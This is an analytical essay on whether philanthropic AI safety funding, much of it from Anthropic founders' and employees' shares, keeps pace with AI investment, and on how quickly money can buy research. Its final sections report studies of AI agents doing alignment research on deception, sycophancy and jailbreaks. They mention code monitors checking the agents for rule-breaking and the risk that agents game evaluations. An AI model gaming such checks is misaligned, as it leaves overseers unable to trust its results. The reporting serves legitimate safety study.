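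Founders and employees can choose where to donate their own money, and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. After interviewing employees and institutions, TechCrunch concluded that much of the money would probably go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research.

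But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and charities in those fields have been preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is stockpiling cheap mobile phones so that more people can receive its payments. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of Anthropic employees. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly supports global health, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work later. Some gifts will be unrelated to effective altruism. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, and the US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would donate to a government savings programme for children.

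The table shows what three possible shares would mean for AI safety research, using Berger's total and the lower total from a 5% payout.

| Share for AI safety research | If donors give $40 billion a year | If donors give $19 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400M | $190M |
| 5% | $2B | $950M |
| 20% | $8B | $3.8B |

The 13 funders expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. A 1% share of even $40 billion a year would add only about a fifth to that. A 5% share would increase funding by at least about half and at most slightly more than double it. A 20% share would at least triple it. The choice of causes therefore matters more here than the pace of giving, because the possible shares vary twentyfold and the annual totals only about twofold.

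A rough guess puts the real share at about 10%. This is the average, weighted by the size of each fortune, if the Public Benefit Fund gives nothing to safety research, the OpenAI Foundation gives 16%, and Anthropic's founders and employees, including the company's match, give 10%. Safety research would then receive between $1.9 billion and $4 billion a year, enough to double or triple the field's funding. The 10% for founders and employees is the least certain assumption, because donors differ widely. Coefficient Giving puts about half its money into AI work, while many generous people give nothing to AI safety.

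Doubling or tripling the field's funding could pay for every good proposal that funders now turn down for lack of money, if the funders had enough grantmakers to find them. But it wouldn't satisfy people who think the need is too large for philanthropy. Even $8 billion is about a seventh of the $54 billion a year that Jones's rough formula, after correction, implies for the United States alone.

### When AI shares fall

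The founders have promised about 1.34 billion shares, so each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of their pledge by about $1.34 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Faisal, and at $88.91 on their second, according to Zinner, which reduced the pledge's value by about $11 billion. Nobody had to cancel a grant as a result, but a charity that hires staff in expectation of this money is taking a risk on a single company's shares.

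When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, some AI safety groups lost promised grants and others had to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a team at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that charities shouldn't have to return money this time. Bankman-Fried's fortune involved fraud, but Anthropic's employees earned their shares honestly, so nobody would have grounds to demand the donations back even if the whole AI industry collapsed. That seems right, but a charity could still lose money that a donor has promised and not yet paid.

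FTX's own investments also show what it costs to need cash at the wrong time. FTX bought a stake in Anthropic in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold the holding of roughly 8% in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If later share issues had halved that stake, it would have been worth around $60 billion when Anthropic listed. The proceeds of the sale were for FTX's creditors, not charity, but a charity that had to sell AI shares in a slump to pay its staff would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

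One of Chen's interviewees thought a crash might not matter much because safety research would then be less urgent, but that is true of only some crashes.

Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares. If AI advances quickly and the companies profit from it, her shares might be worth $300 million. If AI stalls, they might fall to $30 million, but she would also have less reason to worry about AI safety. But AI could advance quickly while cheap competing models take away the companies' profits. She would then have $30 million when she wanted to give $300 million. A serious AI accident could have the same effect, since governments might restrict the companies just as the need for safety research became clear.

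Selling some of the shares early would reduce this risk. If the donor sold half of them at the start and kept the cash, she would have $200 million in the good case and $65 million in the bad ones. Anthropic's founders could do this without losing control of the company, because their 50.1% of the vote comes from a special share, not the ordinary shares they would sell. But people who believe in their company are often reluctant to sell. Transformer reported early in 2026 that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell.

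### Paying for criticism of one's own company

Even if the shares keep rising, some donors may hesitate to fund people who criticise the company that made them rich. Transformer expected little of Anthropic's money to go to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation isn't strong evidence, since a funder could turn PauseAI down because it thinks the campaign won't work. But an outsider can't easily tell which reason applies. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so some of the reporting on this conflict is funded by one of the parties.

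The conflict can affect even well-meaning donors. If a slowdown in AI development cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, the founders' pledge would lose about $22 billion in value. A founder could sincerely conclude that this loss to charities would outweigh the world's gain from the delay. The disagreement would be hardest to settle over AI that does AI research. By thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic treats this as the core of its business plan, and many safety researchers want to slow it down more than any other development.

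Amodei's behaviour is some evidence to the contrary. He owns more than 200 million shares, yet he has called for limits on how fast AI companies advance. But thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do. So a large shareholder can support measures that might lower the value of his shares, but this is little evidence of whether he would pay for a campaign against his company.

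A more practical problem is that donations from AI company employees could compromise independent testing. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers of its safety claims should have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy and is married to Anthropic's president, has written that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. If an auditor received $4 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic's staff, it might still meet the policy's standard because it owned no shares in Anthropic. Yet a harsh report could cost it 40% of its income, even if no one made a threat.

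An auditor could limit this risk by publishing its donors' names and capping donations from employees of any company it reviews. Donors could also give several years' funding in advance, so that they couldn't withdraw it after a report they disliked. That would make it harder to stop funding bad work, but for an auditor, independence seems worth that drawback.

Some donors and funders have already taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. This removes the most obvious conflict, but another remains because the nonprofit has more to give away when Anthropic does well. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders can't see what it funds or whether it has sold any of the shares.

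Anthropic has also put limits on its Public Benefit Fund. The fund's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic says it won't use them for lobbying or political giving. The second limit stops the company from lobbying for itself with money meant for the public, but it would also prevent the fund from paying people to lobby for stricter AI laws.

The Astralis Foundation has gone furthest by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Transformer had listed it among the groups likely to benefit from Anthropic's wealth, but this rule would exclude most of that money. Astralis can keep the rule as long as other rich donors support its work. If most new money for AI safety comes from people who work at AI companies, funders that refuse it will fund a shrinking share of the field.

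## Whether funding has grown as fast as AI

Most of the fortunes made in AI haven't reached charities yet, so the evidence so far is what funders committed between 2024 and 2026. Those commitments grew very quickly, but people still disagree about whether donors are keeping pace, partly because they define the phrase differently.

### What keeping pace could mean

Some people use "keep pace" to mean that donations should grow by the same percentage each year as AI does. Others mean a stable ratio, such as one dollar of safety money for every thousand dollars that companies invest in AI. Still others mean that donors can fund the work that existing safety problems require, however much companies are spending.

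For someone who measures AI by investment, asking whether funding has grown as fast as AI is the same as asking whether the ratio of safety funding to AI investment has held steady, because a ratio stays constant only when both of its parts grow at the same rate. The two tests can give different results for someone who measures AI by what it can do.

Whether funding is sufficient is a separate question from whether it keeps up with AI investment. Suppose the only unsolved safety problem is a proof that costs $40 million a year. If donors give $50 million every year while AI investment doubles, the ratio of safety funding to investment halves, but donors still cover the full cost. Now suppose the unsolved problems cost $1 billion a year, and donors go from giving $1 million to $10 million while AI investment doubles. Funding has grown much faster than investment and the ratio has risen fivefold,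 but donors are paying for only 1% of the work.

### The figures side by side

The easiest measure of AI investment to find is the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, their spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. In January 2026 they expected to spend at least $640 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimates from the companies' guidance that the forecast had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October. It also reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% of their 2024 total, which implies that they spent about $250 billion in 2024.

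OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported, citing the company's finance chief. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, so the latest figure is uncertain.

Two measures of AI ability are in common use. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. The table uses the best scores that METR and Epoch had published by September 2026.

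There are three versions of the donors' figures. The first is Coefficient Giving's own count of its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building. The second is the total for Manifund's 13 funders. The third keeps only Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and Manifund. It also excludes every 2026 entry based on a compiler's estimate, a target, an upper limit, a job advertisement, a private message or a multi-year sum divided evenly across years.

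| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth, 2024–25 | Growth, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, own count | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected | 2.1 times | 2.8 times or more |
| All 13 funders | no figure | $566M | $1,852M | no figure | 3.3 times |
| Five funders with firmer figures | no figure | $450M | $1,128M | no figure | 2.5 times |
| Capital expenditure, four companies | about $250B | $410B | $720B–740B | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
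| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6B | over $20B | about $70B | 3.3 times | 3.5 times |
| METR's time horizon | no figure | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | no figure | at least 4.5 times, in seven months |
| Epoch's index | 142 | 150 | 167 | 8 points | 17 points |
| Coefficient Giving as a share of capital expenditure | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.14% | | |
| All 13 funders as a share of capital expenditure | no figure | 0.14% | 0.25% | | |

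Donations grew faster than capital expenditure in every version of the comparison, but they started very small relative to it. Coefficient Giving's donations have stayed near 0.1% of capital expenditure throughout. The 13 funders together gave about $1 for every $720 of capital expenditure in 2025, and expected to give $1 for every $390 in 2026.

Meanwhile the dollar gap between capital expenditure and donations widened by almost $320 billion. Capital expenditure rose by about $250 for each extra dollar that donors gave. Closing the gap would be a strange goal, because if both kept growing at their 2026 rates, they would meet in about ten years at roughly $200 trillion a year each, which is more than the world economy produces now.

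Funding kept up less well with revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than Coefficient Giving's commitments in both years, and slightly faster than the 13 funders' total in 2026. The comparison uses annualised revenue, which multiplies one recent month by twelve and so overstates a fast-growing company's actual sales for the year. Even so, it isn't clear that funding has grown faster than the AI business.

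Jones's corrected rough formula implies that the United States needs to spend $54 billion a year on AI safety. The 13 funders went from providing 1% of that amount to a little over 3%.

### Other ways to measure investment

Capital expenditure is a poor measure of spending on AI research. It includes data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers and excludes researchers' salaries. The total used here also leaves out other companies that are building heavily, such as SpaceX. If only a tenth of it went on developing new AI models, the 13 funders' 2026 funding would equal about 2.5% of the relevant spending, not 0.25%. The growth comparison is more reliable than this ratio because it would not change as long as that fraction stayed constant.

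The growth figure varies slightly with the method. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, counted $496.7 billion of capital expenditure by the four companies in the first nine months of 2026, up 93% from $257.4 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the same nine months, perhaps because he includes leased equipment. Even at 93%, capital expenditure grew more slowly than donations.

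The 13 funders' giving in 2025 came to 0.2% of the venture capital raised by AI firms worldwide, much the same as its share of capital expenditure. Venture capital might seem the closer comparison, because it goes to companies whose main business is AI. According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), American AI firms raised $194 billion that year, about three-quarters of the world total, which would put that total at around $260 billion.

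Venture capital varies too much from quarter to quarter to be a good benchmark for philanthropic funding. James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, counted about $70 billion for generative AI companies in the second quarter of 2026, half as much as in the first. OpenAI had raised $120 billion in a single round in the first quarter, and Anthropic's $65 billion made up nearly all of the second quarter's total. The largest companies were also starting to raise money on the stock market instead. A donor who matched her giving to venture funding would have halved it in the second quarter, even though AI models kept improving.

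### Why a time horizon can't be set against a budget

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, while donations roughly tripled. On Epoch's index, however, the best score rose by only 11% between August 2025 and September 2026. Donations therefore grew much more slowly than AI by the first measure and much faster by the second, even though both measures track much the same models.

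Percentage growth is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which Epoch's index lacks. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, each model would keep its rank and its distance from the others, but the growth would fall from 11% to 1.5%. The index can still show whether progress is speeding up. Coefficient Giving's chief executive used it that way in March, when he wrote that the index showed no sign of slowing. More models have scored near the top since then. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's latest Fable model on the index.

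A time horizon has a real zero, but a model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. An eightfold increase from one minute to eight might make a chatbot slightly more useful, whereas one from one day to eight days might let an agent run a small project unsupervised. Models are also approaching the limit of what can be measured, since METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

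The horizon matters to donors because a longer one raises the cost of some safety work, such as evaluation, though not of work on theoretical proofs. Suppose an evaluator wants 100 test tasks and pays three skilled people $100 an hour each to do every task, so that it knows how long each takes a human. This costs $30,000 for one-hour tasks, $480,000 for 16-hour tasks, and about $4.8 million for tasks that take a working month. The evaluator's budget would have to grow as fast as the horizon unless it used fewer tasks.

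Most safety budgets presumably fall somewhere between the two, and nobody has published an estimate of where. So the eightfold growth in horizons and threefold growth in donations don't show whether donors fell short, or by how much.

Growth in computing power is hard to use as a benchmark for a similar reason. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Donations haven't matched that rate in either of the last two years. But chips were also improving, so the cost of training rose more slowly than the amount of computing, and donors would have to match the growth in cost.

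### How firm the donors' figures are

The claim that donations outgrew capital expenditure depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's own forecast for 2026, but its public grant lists total $409 million for 2025 and only $287 million for the first ten months of 2026, according to Manifund. An outsider relying on those lists would conclude that the largest funder was cutting back.

The lists leave out at least three large grants from 2026, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute, worth a total of at least $240 million. Adding them brings the total to about $527 million, 29% more than the listed total for all of 2025. That would be slower growth than capital expenditure, even after allowing for the two missing months. The other half of the billion depends on the funder's own statement and on grants still to come in November and December.

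The funder's report that it committed $352 million in August alone is probably accurate. The claim is specific and describes commitments already made, and public lists often lag behind funding decisions. However, the funder made the claim in a post meant to attract founders and staff, and nobody outside the organization can check it yet.

The growth estimate also depends on what is counted. $1 billion is 2.4 times the $409 million on the public lists, but 2.8 times the $351 million in Coefficient Giving's own count. Manifund also describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks generally. If it included the $150 million or more for biosecurity, the AI portion would be about 2.4 times the $351 million. Coefficient Giving's post reports biosecurity separately, so 2.8 times is more likely.

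These differences don't change the result, but careless comparisons across years could. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024. The organisation later counted $168 million for the same year, including $46 million for technical research. Comparing the $63.6 million with the $409 million for 2025 would suggest that giving had grown more than sixfold, while comparing the $168 million with the $157 million that went to technical research in 2025 would suggest that it had fallen.

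Totals are smaller under stricter definitions of AI safety. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts his model of future funding from $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025, less than 40% of the 13 funders' total. By his count, donations that year equaled about 0.05% of capital expenditure.

Investments are a newer problem for counting AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. By default, it then donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that, according to the charity's own page, these investments should total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The same dollar could then appear in the records twice, as support for an AI safety company and as a gift to fight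 malaria. A database that counts only grants might record just the malaria gift.

### Commitments that last several years

The most serious doubt about the growth figures is that they count multi-year grants in a single year. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood and Epoch add at least $138 million to its 2026 total, but they last for several years, so the two groups will have about $58 million a year to spend.

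The delay between committing and spending money would matter little if all grants lasted equally long. For example, if grantees spent half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, Coefficient Giving's money would have paid for about $260 million of work in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. That 2.6-fold increase would still be well ahead of the growth in capital expenditure.

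But grants may be getting longer as they get bigger. In the extreme case, grantees spent all of the 2025 money in 2025 but will spread the 2026 money over two years. Spending would then rise only from $351 million to $500 million, or 1.4 times, which is slower than capital expenditure grew. If the 2026 grants lasted 1.6 years on average instead, the two would grow equally fast. Some of the 2025 money was surely for several years too, so the growth in spending is probably between 1.4 times and the growth in grants. Coefficient Giving could settle the question by publishing what it paid out each year.

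Companies' figures work the same way. A data centre that Amazon builds in 2026 will run for many years, but its whole construction cost appears at once.

### One fortune's share of the growth

Much of the growth that outsiders can verify comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total nearly doubled in 2026, but almost all of the increase was Moskovitz's money. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the earlier rounds, gave $34.1 million of the main round, compared with a total of $35 million in 2025. He was also on a tentative list of Lightcone Commons' first funders for $10 million, on condition that others gave as much. Even with that $10 million, his giving would have grown by only about a quarter, far less than capital expenditure.

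In Manifund's list, funding from sources other than Coefficient Giving appears to have grown fastest, from $157 million to $852 million, a factor of 5.4. But $650 million of the $852 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, none of which has a firm figure for 2026. It's quite possible that many new donors are arriving, but these numbers aren't good evidence of it.

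Coefficient Giving can't keep up this rate alone. Its total giving for all causes rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, while its AI commitments doubled. AI's share of its giving therefore rose from about a quarter to about a third, and in 2026 it should be about half of roughly $2 billion. If its AI giving nearly tripled again in 2027, it would exceed the total the organisation expected to give to all causes in 2026.

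### Whether the jump makes up for earlier years

Funding is hard to track over longer periods because each source covers different funders. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) described fast growth since the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and put total spending at about $9 million for 2017. That estimate was published in February and presumably left out the $30 million grant to OpenAI that year. The 13 funders' $1.85 billion in 2026 is around 200 times the $9 million estimate, which implies growth of roughly 80% a year over nine years. Capital expenditure grew at about the same rate in 2026, but that was an exceptional year. However, a field can easily grow this fast when it starts with almost nothing.

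The average also includes a slump. Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending peaked at $82 million in 2021, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and was $46 million in 2024 by Open Philanthropy's own count. The two counts may not cover exactly the same grants, but a fall of over two-fifths is too large to be just a difference in method. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's funding barely grew, from $33 million in 2023 to $35 million in 2025. Over the same years, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch estimates that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

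In dollars, new commitments have more than made up for the drop in Open Philanthropy's technical spending from 2022 to 2024. Holding that spending at its 2021 peak would have cost $246 million over the three years, less than Open Philanthropy committed to AI in August 2026 alone. Even raising it by half every year would have cost about $584 million, well below what Open Philanthropy expected to commit in 2026. But the new money can't supply the four years' experience that a researcher who started on a grant in 2022 would have by now.

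### What 2027 would take

Bank of America expects the big data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If that figure covers the same four companies, the 13 funders would have to give nearly $3 billion to keep their giving at 0.25% of the companies' spending. That is about $1.1 billion more than in 2026, a smaller increase than they expected to make in 2026.

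The companies may also run short of cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. If the four cut their capital expenditure in half and donors still gave $1.85 billion, the ratio would double to 0.5%, but safety research would have no more money than before. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would probably give less after such a cut, so the ratio might not stay higher for long.

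## Whether more money buys research quickly

The 13 funders expected their giving to more than triple from 2025 to 2026, but the number of safety researchers has been growing much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time posts, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 400. Technical staff grew by 21% a year, according to the analysis's model.

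At the hypothetical Chicago lab, each new researcher costs about $333,000 a year, including computing time. At that price, the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would pay for around 5,500 people for a year, or 2,800 for two years. A field of 1,100 people growing by 21% to 26% a year would take four to five years to reach 2,800. Unless the count of 1,100 is badly wrong, much of the money will have to go to computing power or higher pay, or sit in grantees' bank accounts.

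The count could be badly wrong. Its author guessed the number of staff at each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and listed only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One commenter noted that the author had revised past estimates upwards and suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. If the field is twice as large as the count, it would reach 2,800 in about a year.

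The 21% growth rate is probably a little low, because the model assumes every organisation has had its current staff since it was founded. The author's two estimates for technical staff, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26% a year, though the second covers more organisations. Another commenter thought the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year.

### What has to wait

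A safety project needs researchers, someone to manage them, computing power, and access to the models it studies. A donor can buy computing power within days. Good researchers and managers take months to find, and AI companies decide who gets access to their unreleased models.

Even a project with all of these has steps that can't start until earlier ones finish. The table gives an invented timetable for one study at the Chicago lab.

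| Step | Months | What more money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a researcher | 5 | Improve the offer, but not shorten a notice period |
| Choose a question and design the tests | 2 | Very little |
| Run the experiments | 4 | Pay for more chips, so that more tests run at once |
| Check the results and write them up | 3 | Pay for a second reader, once there are results to read |

Suppose a study takes 14 months, four of which are spent running experiments. If the lab buys enough chips to halve the experiment time, the study takes 12 months. With unlimited chips it would still take ten. The real saving would be smaller, because researchers often design the second experiment after seeing the results of the first. The lab could run three studies side by side and get three results after 14 months, but it wouldn't get the first one any sooner.

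Running more studies at once also raises the cost of each one. The lab's eight researchers cost about $2.7 million a year and finish eight studies between them. A donor doubles the budget, and the lab hires eight more people. The two senior staff have far more people to supervise, so they catch mistakes later, and each researcher's output falls by a quarter. As a result, the 16 researchers finish 12 studies a year.

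The lab has doubled its budget and raised its output from eight studies to twelve. The average cost of a study has risen from $333,000 to $444,000, but the four extra studies cost $667,000 each, and a donor should compare that higher figure with other grants. The extra studies may also be less valuable than the first eight, if the lab had already started on its best ideas.

### Trainees, managers and pay

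Many people want to do AI safety research. About 2,200 applied to the summer 2026 programme at MATS, which made around 120 offers. It was the largest programme MATS had run, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. By autumn, MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni worked in the field, down from the 80% it used to report. If the same share of the summer fellows go on to work in the field, that cohort will add 90 people.

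Some of those 90 would have entered the field anyway, since a programme that accepts one applicant in 18 selects people who have other options. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research skills and 30 with strengthening their CV. Those who cited their CV might have become equally good researchers without the programme, but they might have struggled to get hired. Successful alumni were also more likely to answer the survey.

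Experienced people are harder to find than trainees. A hundred mentors would be one in 11 of the people in the 2025 count, and they have their own research to do. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It also says the field is short of executives. But research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and project managers or executive coaches with some knowledge of the field can do the job well. If organisations are willing to hire outsiders, donors could probably relieve the shortage of research managers faster than the shortage of senior scientists.

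Nonprofits also have to compete with AI companies for staff. Anthropic pays fellows in its four-month safety programme $3,850 a week (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). MATS offers $19,200 for its 12-week winter 2027 programme, or $1,600 a week, plus free housing and food. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work there full-time on safety. Trainee stipends are only a rough guide to what these organisations pay permanent staff.

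MATS could match Anthropic's weekly rate for about $3.2 million per cohort of 120, but this would not add any fellows. The money would be well spent if it attracted better researchers or kept people from taking jobs that make AI more capable, but otherwise MATS would be paying more for the same research.

Computing power now costs about as much as people do, at least for trainees. Anthropic gives each fellow roughly $15,000 of computing a month, slightly less than the stipend. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows $12,000 of computing each and has doubled that to $24,000 for the winter, more than it pays them. At Anthropic's rate, eight researchers at the Chicago lab would use $1.4 million of computing a year, over half the lab's budget. Buying computing power is the easiest way for an organisation to spend a large grant quickly, but it helps only if the researchers have enough good experiments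 to run.

### FAR.AI's expansion

FAR.AI is an example of the demands that fast growth places on an organisation. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it planned to use its $30 million of commitments from 2025 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, take at least 20 fellows a year, start a technical governance team, and hold three research workshops a year instead of two. The 15 researchers would therefore have to absorb about 35 newcomers in a year, though the fellows wouldn't all come at once.

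The announcement doesn't say how long the money is meant to last. If it lasts three years, it comes to $10 million a year, or $333,000 for each of 30 researchers, and some of that has to pay for fellows and workshops. FAR.AI has several large funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That should help with hiring, since FAR.AI can offer long-term jobs that don't depend on one donor.

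FAR.AI hopes that by 2028 it will have achieved three to five major technical breakthroughs and influenced the safety standards that leading AI companies adopt. Papers from 2026 will be poor evidence of whether the expansion worked, because the original 15 researchers probably began many of them before the new staff arrived. A better test would be to compare output per researcher in 2027 with output per researcher in 2025, and to see whether any company changed what it does as a result. If output per researcher fell by a quarter, as in the Chicago example, FAR.AI would still be doing 50% more research than before.

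### Hiring AI agents instead

Donors could avoid some of these delays if AI agents did the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented an experiment on whether agents can help alignment research keep up with AI models that now help build their successors. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

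Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

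Adding agents also has diminishing returns, since a tenth agent might mostly repeat what the other nine had tried. When Wen and colleagues started each agent in a different direction, the group improved quickly. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the approach on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five public tests. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking.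 The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which more fairly describes problems that already have several public tests.

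For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the result and passed the capability check.

That comparison favours the agents because they had about 150 tries at each problem, and the best of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

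Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned in an eight-hour day.

For a problem with good tests, money can buy research within days. But it is hard to spend much this way, because a million dollars would pay for about a thousand such runs and the field doesn't have a thousand problems with good tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. For now, funding that design work mostly means paying people.

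Money also can't buy the most relevant version of the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked a weaker Claude model, Sonnet 5, to fix the ten problems in an early version of a stronger one, Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The team could run this experiment because they were working with Anthropic. Outside researchers can use the published code, but they would have to apply it to open models.

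### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, and separate credits for chips. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

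Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised most of the colleagues whom Kirgis's team had asked for predictions. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on.

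Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than the model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people had already chosen the tests, and agents could see from their scores when an idea was bad. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no such score.

These agents also left more than half of their AI budget unspent, so a larger grant wouldn't have helped.

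Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers in mind, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may already do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

If agents are good at engineering and bad at judgement, donors should want to fund different people. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, reports that organisations have mostly wanted "iterators", who develop an existing research agenda through experiments. That is starting to change as organisations grow and coding agents make the engineering easier. People who can define a new agenda should become more valuable, but training them takes longer than a summer.

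### Who checks the work

Someone also has to check whether the agents' results are right. Paying a person $150 an hour to spend half an hour on each of the 150 methods from one of Chen and colleagues' runs would cost about $11,000, nearly 12 times as much as running the agents. The less reviewers trust the score, the more methods they have to read beyond the few that scored best.

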